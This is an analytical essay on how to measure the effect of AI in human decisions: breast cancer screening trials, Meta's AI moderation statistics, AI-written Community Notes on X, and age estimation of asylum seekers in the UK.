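Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. Lång and colleagues note that overtreatment is most likely with low-grade in situ cancers, because these may never progress. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, and about half of the additional in situ cancers were of the highest grade.

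*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, interprets the small, node-negative invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The grades of the in situ cancers are better evidence for that view than the size of the invasive ones, because a small tumour that has not spread could be either a dangerous one caught early or one that grows too slowly to matter. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

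Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers found with AI are dangerous or harmless. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find more cancers in the control group at the next round, and the gap in total cancers between the groups should shrink. If the extra cancers were harmless and only the AI detects them, the gap should remain. This comparison works only while the control group is still screened without AI. If the programme adopts AI for everyone, radiologists may find the same harmless cancers in the control group, which would shrink the gap and make overdiagnosis look like early detection.

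### When radiologists choose which mammograms to read with AI

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI but did not randomise anyone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Its authors include staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI.

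Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose between their usual software and Vara's viewer. The viewer tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal". It also had a "safety net", which appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal that the AI rated highly suspicious. It then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted the report through Vara's viewer.

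During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had a better zoom, and it was easier to discuss a difficult case when everyone had used the same program. This switching made women with cancer more likely to end up in the control group.

Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI viewer can make a useless AI look harmful. Suppose 100,000 women are screened, and 600 have a cancer that radiologists will find with or without AI. The AI tags 60,000 mammograms as normal, including 10 that show cancer. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 60% of the tagged mammograms and 50% of the other 40,000. The AI group will then have 301 cancers among 56,000 women, or 5.4 per 1,000, and the control group 299 among 44,000, or 6.8 per 1,000. The AI will seem to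 have reduced detection by a fifth.

Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with one that weights each mammogram according to how often the same pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms with the same tag. If a pair used it for 900 of 1,000 tagged mammograms, each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 gets a weight of 0.9, so each set has a total weight of 90. Relative to their size, groups count most when the pair used the viewer for about half of the mammograms.

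The weighting changed the results considerably. The table gives rates per 1,000 women.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Some correction was clearly necessary, and several other methods gave similar results. But the findings depend on the weighting, which more than doubled the gain in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The weighting cannot correct for factors it doesn't include that influenced which program radiologists chose. If a radiologist opened an untagged mammogram in Vara's viewer, noticed a possible tumour and switched programs to zoom in, the weighting would not fully correct for the switch, and the AI would look less useful than it was.

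The researchers also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found an effect of 0.8%, close to the zero they expected. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check does not rule out a bias more than half as large as the measured gain.

The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their decision after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the overall gain of one per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

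Overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancers rose by about 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose by about 8%, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The published results do not include interval cancers, which the researchers plan to examine after two to three years of follow-up. Follow-up should also show how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected marked real cancers.

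### Letting the AI clear mammograms, or speak last

A Spanish study, AITIC, went further than MASAI and left low-risk mammograms unread. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8% and failed the test for non-inferiority. Detection improved with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

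Other results seem to support leaving such mammograms unread, but they count only the cancers that radiologists found. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. In PRAIM's AI group, they found 20 among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal. The radiologists could see the scores or tags and may have looked less carefully because of them. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. Hurried readers may have missed cancers that the AI also missed, so interval cancers are the better test here, particularly for mammograms that nobody reads.

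Some studies withhold the AI's result until people have decided. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes Britain's GEMINI study, in which two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the mammogram for one, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. The first readers could not defer to the AI, so any cancer found in the extra review is one that the usual process had missed. The drawback is that this arrangement cannot prevent unnecessary recalls, because the AI's result can only add to them.

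Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study also hid the AI's result from the radiologists who first read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that a high AI score could send a case to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiologists and the AI read the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

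Comparing combinations of readers on the same women removes differences between groups, but it makes interval cancers harder to use. When only the second radiologist spots a tumour, doctors treat it, so nobody can know whether it would have been diagnosed before the next screening round if the AI had replaced that radiologist.

ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial, used AI to decide which women might need an MRI as well as a mammogram. Researchers invited women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and offered MRI to a random half of those who agreed (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, 2024). *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among women who had the MRI. Because all the women had high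 AI scores, this comparison measures what MRI adds for such women. It doesn't test whether AI improves the reading of mammograms, or how well MRI would work for women chosen another way.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, notes that only one randomised trial had shown increased detection, in one country and with one AI system. EDITH, a much larger British trial, could change that. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million over three years.

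The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial will randomly assign each clinic day to standard reading or to one of two arrangements with AI, so radiologists cannot pick which mammograms to read with AI, as they could in PRAIM. It will also randomly assign each centre one of several approved AI tools, which should show whether the results depend on the product used.

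EDITH's primary outcomes are detection and recall rates, so a gain in detection in its first results could be partly overdiagnosis. But the University of Warwick, which runs the trial, plans to follow the women for four more years. The NHS normally screens every three years, so that follow-up should cover the interval cancers and, for most women, the next screening.

### The earlier generation of detection software

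In the late 1990s and 2000s, many American clinics adopted computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. Early reader studies were promising, but the benefit did not appear in routine practice. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced the software, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though this could have been chance (p = 0.09). Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false alarms and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that the software's use in screening "could ultimately not be justified".

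One reason to distrust reader studies is that people read mammograms differently in them than in routine screening. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, which used a collection with a high proportion of cancers, radiologists without AI cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in routine screening cleared 98%, but they found fewer of the cancers (61% instead of 81%). The study's readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Even so, a tool that helps readers who flag a third of healthy women may do little in routine screening, where readers flagged only 2%.

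The newer software, Transpara, has better evidence. The MASAI trial tested it in routine screening, randomly assigning women and following them long enough to count interval cancers. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 24%, and false alarms did not increase. Transpara's developers also trained it partly on earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed, so it could learn from more than the cases people got right.

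Clinics also use the AI differently from the MASAI trial, which limited marks to the 30% or so of examinations with the highest scores, to avoid distracting readers and causing false alarms. In the trial, the AI also saved work by removing most second readings. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have few second readings to remove, and MASAI's comparison with double reading does not show how much they would gain.

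The old concern about in situ cancers remains. In both MASAI and PRAIM, their detection rose faster than detection of invasive cancers. PRAIM's results look more like Fenton's, with many more in situ cancers detected and little clear change in invasive ones. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that current AI may still be too sensitive to calcifications, small calcium deposits that are a typical sign of in situ cancer.

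### The effect of a workflow and the effect of deference

MASAI changed several things at once. Most mammograms had one reader instead of two, and radiologists saw a risk score, sometimes marks on the images, and an instruction to recall almost everyone in the top 1% of risk. Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence of augmentation: it compares the effect of all these changes together with that of two unaided radiologists. It doesn't test complementarity, because no group had its recalls decided by the AI alone.

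The trial also does not show how often radiologists deferred to the AI, or whether they were right to. Lång and colleagues designed it to exploit automation bias. They hoped a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. Because the false-positive rate did not change, they inferred that seeing the scores and marks had not introduced a harmful bias.

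This inference is weak, because having one reader instead of two tends to reduce false alarms by itself. Radiologists could have accepted some of the AI's false alarms, and the switch to one reader could have removed a similar number. A radiologist who defers to a low AI score could also dismiss a visible cancer, which would not raise the false-positive rate.

The number of interval cancers does not separate these effects either. Suppose the AI's marks prevented 30 interval cancers, but its low scores led radiologists to overlook 19 tumours that later surfaced as interval cancers. The trial would record 11 fewer interval cancers, the same as if the marks had prevented 11 and the low scores had caused none. A hospital could do much better by hiding the low scores in the first case, but would gain nothing by hiding them in the second.

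Researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial. If they did so afterwards, they could compare how many cancers radiologists found in low-scoring mammograms in each group. But the difference would combine the effect of seeing a low score with the effect of losing the second reader. To separate the two, a trial would need another group in which one radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms without knowing the score.

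## What platforms' data show about moderation and Community Notes

Moderation has no equivalent of a cancer registry, which can show years later that a radiologist missed a tumour. The companies that make moderation decisions also hold most of the data about them, so outsiders often have little more than a summary figure. In November 2026, Meta gave the Guardian one such figure, but its employees gave the newspaper a very different account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises both.

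Meta said its newer AI systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content", and find 10% more violations. Employees said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

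Both accounts could be true. For example, 80% of human reviewers' mistakes in a test might be on posts in major languages. If the AI made 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers on those posts and 15% more on the rest, it would make 13% fewer overall, but employees who work in the other languages would see moderation getting worse. Users could also be worse off even if first decisions improved, because fewer people remain to correct the mistakes. The employees' account also has weaknesses, because staff hear about failures more often than routine successes, and they gave no error counts.

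### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta's figure compares AI alone with people, so it is evidence for replacing reviewers. It doesn't test whether AI assistance improves their work, although Meta (2026) describes AI and people as "each strengthening the other" in its March 2026 announcement of the new systems.

The figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers remove 910 of 1,510 violating posts and miss 600, and also remove 90 permitted posts. An AI that finds 10% more violations removes 1,001 and misses 509. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, 13% fewer is about 78 instead of 90. If it also includes missed violations, the human reviewers make 690 mistakes and the AI makes about 600, of which 91 are wrongful removals. The AI would then fit Meta's description while wrongly removing about as many posts as the human reviewers.

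The average 10% gain may hide large differences between policies. In March, Meta reported that in early tests AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta averaged ten policy areas equally, for example, a doubling in one would account for the whole 10% gain, and the other nine would show none on average. Meta may weight policies differently, and the March and November figures may come from different systems. If they describe the same system, though, the AI must have done much less well on other policies.

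Most of the other results in the March announcement include no comparison with human review. The AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but Meta did not say how many legitimate messages or accounts it also blocked. User reports about impersonators of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, which suggests fewer impersonators, though the number of reports also depends on how willing users are to file them. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but this does not show how well they work in each language.

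To interpret the November figure, an outsider would need answers to several questions:

| Question | What Meta has said | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the right answers? | It compares AI with its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment | Their mistakes count as correct answers |
| Did they see the AI's decision first? | Its description of the tests does not say | They may have adopted some of its mistakes |
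| Which posts and languages were in the test? | It gives the languages covered, but not the mix in the test | Easy posts or major languages may dominate |
| Who were the humans, and what did they see? | "Humans" in November, "review teams" in March | They may already have had help from older software |

The first of these questions matters more because Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. If similar reviewers also set the answer key, any mistakes the AI learned from them will count as correct.

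The same report had the 13% and 10% figures by mid-2026, so Meta's "latest tests" in November either repeated an older result or happened to match it. By then, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta expected them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, but Meta rejected these complaints.

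### Checking a sample of removals

Meta regularly publishes one measure of its mistakes, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates it by having people label a sample of removed posts again and using the new labels as the reference labels. Sometimes two people label a post and a third breaks any tie.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide results, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). At those rates, the second reviewers judged roughly one removal in eleven or twelve to be a mistake.

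Meta acknowledges that the people who label the sample also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of violating posts and 5% of non-violating posts, independently of the original decision, a measured precision of 91% corresponds to a true precision of almost 96%. Deference to the original decision would instead make the measured precision too high. Every post in the sample is one that Meta removed, so reviewers may guess the original decision even if nobody tells them. If they approve every correct removal and 30% of the wrongful ones, a measured precision of 91% corresponds to a true precision of only 87%. Mixing in posts that Meta left up, and hiding which were which, would make the second reviews more independent.

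Precision also leaves out missed violations, so a platform that removes only the most blatant posts can have excellent precision and still leave a great deal of abuse online. Instagram's improvement came while Meta was introducing new AI, but the company had also been narrowing its proactive enforcement to severe violations since early 2025. Crediting AI with the improvement would require more evidence.

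The number of people affected by wrongful removals can rise even as precision improves. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes an estimate of total wrongful removals based on precision and the number of posts removed. If precision rises from 90% to 92% while removals go from 100 million to 150 million, wrongful removals increase from 10 million to 12 million. Meta emphasises that fewer than one in 1,000 posts on its platforms is wrongfully removed. That rate is calculated over all posts, including holiday photographs and birthday greetings that no reviewer would have doubted. On 200 billion posts, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 200 million mistakes.

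Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives had doubled for three days, the quarter's total would have been only about 3% higher.

### Estimating what moderators missed

Platforms estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, to find out how much abuse remains. They label a random sample of what people saw, which includes posts that nobody reported and no software flagged. Prevalence therefore usefully complements precision, but it is sensitive to how reviewers label the sample.

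On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, which affected the labels. If that is right, the change in labelling raised measured prevalence by about half, while the AI's advertised improvements, on different measures, are 13% and 10%. Anyone comparing two years' figures could easily confuse a change in labelling with a change in moderation.

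Meta also announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The fall may be real, but if the models that label the sample miss the same kinds of violations as the models that remove posts, the measured prevalence will exclude those violations. To check for this, people who cannot see the AI's labels could label a random part of each sample.

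Even with perfect labels, prevalence would not isolate the effect of AI, because it also changes with world events. Meta, for example, attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on both platforms in the first half of 2026 to such events. Isolating AI's effect would take a randomised trial, and there appears to be no public one with professional moderators. The experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* tested people who report illegal posts, not the moderators who decide what happens to those posts.

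### Why successful appeals are a poor error rate

Appeals are an imperfect test of moderation decisions, though they seem simpler than other tests. A second reviewer confirms or reverses each disputed decision, but users choose which decisions to appeal, and the reviewers are not always right.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly. Authors appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the justified ones, and the second reviewers decide every appeal correctly. They receive 725 appeals and restore 270 posts. The platform could report that it reversed 37% of appeals or 2.7% of removals, but its true error rate is 9%.

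If the platform then hides the appeal button behind three more menus and appeals fall by half, it will restore only 135 posts. Errors will appear to have halved if they are counted by restored posts, although moderation has not improved. Meta's employees told the Guardian that mistakes had become harder to fix, so a fall in successful appeals at Meta would not be good evidence that its AI is making fewer mistakes.

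The number of restored posts is also an imperfect measure of moderation mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company also restores posts when circumstances change, and can do so without an appeal. Users cannot appeal when there are extreme safety concerns. Appeals against removals also don't measure missed violations.

Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults. A cluster of successful appeals in one language or about one rule indicates where to look, but doesn't show how common the fault is.

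### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. They must also publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed.

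The language breakdown can show high error rates in individual languages that barely affect worldwide figures. If one language accounts for 1% of removals and half of those are wrong, while precision in the other languages is 91%, overall precision is still 90.6%. But the requirement covers only the EU's official languages, which leaves out Urdu, Arabic and Swahili.

The Act does not specify who should decide which answers are right, so platforms can use different methods. One may count decisions reversed on appeal as errors, while another relabels a random sample. In the invented example, the same moderation would have an error rate of 2.7% by the first method and 9% by the second. Someone comparing the two platforms by these rates would probably choose the wrong one.

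The larger omission is that platforms must publish an error rate for automated tools, but not for people working alone or for people who see AI output. Stenzel and Kettemann (2026), in *Better Together*, argue that the Act fails to recognise how people and machines jointly produce moderation decisions, and they propose a code of conduct for how the two interact. Mahlow's review found that "human in the loop" is used inconsistently, which makes the problem worse because a platform can use the phrase for a person who studies each post or for one who approves the AI's answer in a few seconds.

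Human involvement can also distort the reported error rate. Under the Act, platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. If those staff see the AI's original verdict and defer to it, the platform will reverse fewer decisions and its AI will appear more accurate.

### Scoring notes by agreement across viewpoints

Meta can settle what its own rules mean, but Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) has no such authority. Users write and rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

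The scoring algorithm explains each rating as a sum of several parts:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the last term accounts for most of the difference and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, viewpoint can't explain the high ratings, so the helpfulness score rises. As in the methods that infer answers from agreement, nobody supplies an answer key. But the helpfulness score estimates whether people across the political range approve of a note, which may differ from whether the note is true.

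### A field test of AI-written notes

X lets outside developers run AI writers that propose notes, which go through the same rating process as notes written by people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. Software then checked the links, the length and whether the wording sounded like opinion. The AI writer did not see other people's notes.

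It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on some of the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of both sets of notes from 42,521 raters.

X showed 18.0% of the human notes to all users, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes, but the two kinds of note were written under different conditions. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

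The Community Notes algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In a simplified version, a note's score might be its average approval above the norm multiplied by n / (n + 10), where n is the number of ratings. If two equally good notes both averaged 0.5, one with 51 ratings would score 0.42 and one with 22 would score 0.34. If X showed notes that scored at least 0.40, users would see only the first.

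Li and Bakker corrected for unequal exposure in several ways. For their main comparison of notes, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. They also compared notes written at about the same time.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to all users, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Shown to all users, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
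| Officially rated unhelpful, all notes | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average score, all notes | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score, same raters for every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The difference in the last row was statistically significant, but the one in the second row was not. So unequal exposure probably explains most of the human notes' apparent lead, but the evidence that the AI's notes were better is weaker. When the researchers paired AI and human notes on the same post and gave every post equal weight, the AI's note scored higher in 46.4% of pairs (95% confidence interval 42.8% to 50.1%). That comparison used X's original scores, which still favour notes with more ratings. When the same person rated both notes in a pair, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI's note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

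The AI's advantage was clearest in individual ratings, which the researchers scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. After adjusting for differences between notes and between raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. On a simple average of ratings per note, the AI did better across the political range, but the adjusted result suggests that much of its lead came from the centre and the left. An algorithm that rewards agreement between opposing sides gives less credit for such a lead.

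Raters could see that the AI's notes came from AI, so the ratings also reflect what they think of AI. Someone who distrusts AI may rate a good note too low, and an enthusiast may rate a poor one too high. AI may also have helped with some of the human notes. About 2.6% of them linked to Grok, X's chatbot, and other writers may have used AI without linking to it. The study therefore compares one automated writer with whatever people on X do now. X needs that comparison for practical purposes, but it doesn't test AI against people working without AI.

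### Experienced writers and the number of notes

An average human note is a fairly low standard, because many contributors have little practice. The AI had a larger share of its notes shown than did 78% of the people who had written at least 30 notes. The human writers chose which posts to write about, while the AI depended on posts that others had flagged, so the ranking reflects skill at choosing posts as well as skill at writing notes.

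Comparing the quality of notes also leaves out the main thing an AI can add, which is more notes. Of the 1,597 posts in the study, 783 had no human-written note. Users can still be better informed if an AI's notes are only as good as people's but cover posts that people would never reach. The extra notes take up raters' time, though, and some are unnecessary. Raters said the note was not needed in 36.6% of the ratings that criticised an AI note, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally.

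Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 article in Indicator, in which Alexios Mantzarlis reported that eight AI bots were writing half of X's Community Notes. If one bot relies on a faulty source or misinterprets a common type of post, it can repeat the mistake across thousands of notes, whereas thousands of separate people would be less likely to make the same one. Li and Bakker's results come from one carefully documented AI writer, and the others may be better or worse. If people stop writing notes because a bot usually gets there first, future evaluators will have fewer human notes for comparison, and those notes will come from an unusual group of people.

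### Can helpfulness stand in for accuracy?

There are good reasons to think that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate. A false note has to win over raters on both sides, including some with a motive to find its errors, and raters can check its links. The AI had its largest advantages on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are easy to find, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content, which its tools could not detect well. We would expect this pattern if raters were responding to the quality of the evidence. Surface style does not seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. When Li and Bakker accounted for length, number of links, reading difficulty, tone and toxicity, the advantage among centrist raters fell only from 0.104 to 0.088.

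Agreement across viewpoints may also be the right standard for some disputes. When the evidence on a tax cut conflicts, a professional fact-checker's verdict is open to dispute too. A note that both supporters and opponents of the tax cut find fair may be more useful than a verdict that one side is right.

But ratings depend on more than accuracy. The tags raters attached suggest that they preferred the AI's notes mainly for better sources and more neutral language. Among critical ratings, 24.0% of those for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes included the tag "incorrect", a difference that could be due to chance. AI notes received fewer critical ratings, so a smaller share of all their raters may have thought them wrong. Even so, the tags provide no direct evidence that raters preferred the AI's notes because they were more accurate.

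The preference for the AI's sources is also hard to interpret. The outlets cited in AI notes scored higher for factual reporting on the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check than those cited in human notes, but the site covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of people's. Human writers linked to X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI. A social media post is a weak source for a claim about vaccines, but if the question is whether a politician posted a certain sentence, the original post is better evidence than a newspaper's account.

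Raters can find an accurate note unhelpful or an inaccurate one helpful. An accurate note that embarrasses one party may get high ratings from that party's opponents and low ratings from its supporters, so X never shows it. A note that repeats a misconception common to both sides may get high ratings from both. An accurate note under an obvious joke deserves its low rating.

The difference between approval and accuracy is more of a problem when comparing AI with people than when choosing which notes to show. In notes written by people, a calm tone and good links may indicate that the writer checked the facts. A language model can produce a calm tone whether or not it has interpreted the evidence correctly. Li and Bakker also designed their AI note writer partly to win approval, by requesting sources from across the political spectrum and filtering out wording that sounded like opinion. Both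 steps may improve accuracy, but they could also raise the score of a note that is wrong. A higher score is therefore good evidence that people accept AI notes, but only weak evidence that those notes contain fewer errors.

Fact-checkers could compare the accuracy of AI and human notes by checking a random sample of each without knowing who wrote them or how raters had scored them. They would need more than 400 AI notes and 400 human notes to reliably detect a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy. In Li and Bakker's study, X showed only 211 AI notes and 240 human notes to all users, so checking just those would probably miss a difference of that size.

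## Checking a person's age when no document settles it

Most people can prove their age with a passport or birth certificate, and online services rely on this when they use software to check ages. The software estimates each user's age, and the service asks for other proof only when the estimate is too close to the limit. According to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, services for over-18s commonly set a "challenge age" of 25. They admit users whom the software estimates to be 25 or older and ask the rest to prove their age another way. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans have used estimates based on users' faces. Some services also predict age from behaviour, such as what a user watches, and can ask for other proof when a prediction is doubtful.

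This is a kind of routed review in which a document settles the doubtful cases. Someone who checks a passport only has to confirm that it is genuine and read the date of birth, so the software's estimate is unlikely to mislead them. But if a user without documents asks for a person to review their selfie, the reviewer has to guess an age from the same photo. If the reviewer can also see the software's estimate, this becomes assisted review, and a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong decision.

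The accuracy figures in POST's briefing are for software alone, so they don't show whether estimates help reviewers. Yoti, a company that sells age checks, reports an average error of 1.3 years for 13- to 17-year-olds. The Home Office puts the error of the best systems at about 2.5 years around ages 16 to 18. An error of either size could lead the software to confuse a 17-year-old with an adult. One reason for these errors, according to the UK government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, is that developers have too few good, representative photographs of children for training and testing.

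Appeals reveal the software's mistakes only for people who have a document, such as a passport, and a reason to show it. This is called selective verification. Say 10,000 adults and 1,000 minors try to join a service, and the software turns away 2,000 of the adults and lets in 50 of the minors. If 60% of the rejected adults upload a document, the service learns of 1,200 mistakes. It doesn't learn about the other 800 adults, or about the 50 minors, who have no reason to appeal. If different software rejected 1,000 adults and let in 200 minors, successful appeals would fall by half at the same appeal rate. The change would look like an improvement, although four times as many minors were getting in.

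### The rule at the UK border

People who reach Britain in small boats often have no documents. When immigration officers doubt that someone who claims to be a child is under 18, they make an "initial age decision" based mainly on appearance and demeanour. The Home Office lets them treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". If doubt remains, officers treat the person as a child and pass the case to a local authority, whose social workers often carry out a fuller assessment. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office should “engage and communicate better” with local authorities*, inspectors found that frontline officers largely decide for themselves what "significantly" means, often under pressure to work quickly.

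Mistakes can do serious harm. If officers treat a child as an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and can face detention. If they treat an adult as a child, the adult may end up in a home or school with children. Jha (2026) notes in *Classified Before Heard* that officers can make the decision without a social worker, and that the person cannot appeal it, only seek judicial review.

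The Home Office plans to give officers face-based age estimates from 2027, after testing the software throughout 2026. The stated purpose is to let officers "test their judgement" against the estimate, but officers would still make the decision. They would not use the software if they were satisfied from the start that someone was a child.

That condition will probably make the software less accurate on children at the border than in general tests. The children officers doubt tend to look old for their age, and software that analyzes the same faces is likely to overestimate their ages too.

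### Why 22 out of 29 is not an error rate

To find out whether estimates improve these decisions, the Home Office needs to know how often officers are wrong without them. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. According to Jha, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults and found that 22 were children.

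Other accounts give 22 out of 38. They include *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, from the immigration news service EIN, and reports from the law firm Browne Jacobson and the trade publication Biometric Update. The figures would be consistent if 38 people disputed the decision and local authorities had finished assessing 29 of them. The share found to be children is 76% with 29 as the denominator and 58% with 38.

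Neither figure is the officers' error rate, because people who dispute a decision are not typical of everyone it affects. For example, officers might treat 1,000 people as adults when 100 of them are really children. If 80 of the children and 40 of the adults dispute the decision, and social workers judge every case correctly, they will overturn 67% of the disputed decisions, even though only 10% of the officers' decisions were wrong. If another 40 adults disputed theirs, the share overturned would fall to 50%, but the officers' error rate would still be 10%.

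The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) reports that 1,885 people nationally were judged adults at their first assessment between July and December 2025. By April 2026, 949 of them had gone on to another assessment. Of these, 377 were still waiting for a decision and 326 had been found to be children, which is 17% of everyone first judged an adult and 57% of those with a new decision.

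The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that supports refugees, collected its own figures from 85 local authorities for 2025. EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics* reports that councils assessed 1,454 young people whom the Home Office had placed in adult accommodation or detention and found that 755 were children.

| Who is counted | Found to be children | Share |
|---|---|---|
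| Inspectors' sample: people treated as adults whose cases councils had decided | 22 of 29 | 76% |
| Inspectors' sample: people who disputed being treated as adults | 22 of 38 | 58% |
| National figures: people first judged adults who had a new decision | 326 of 572 | 57% |
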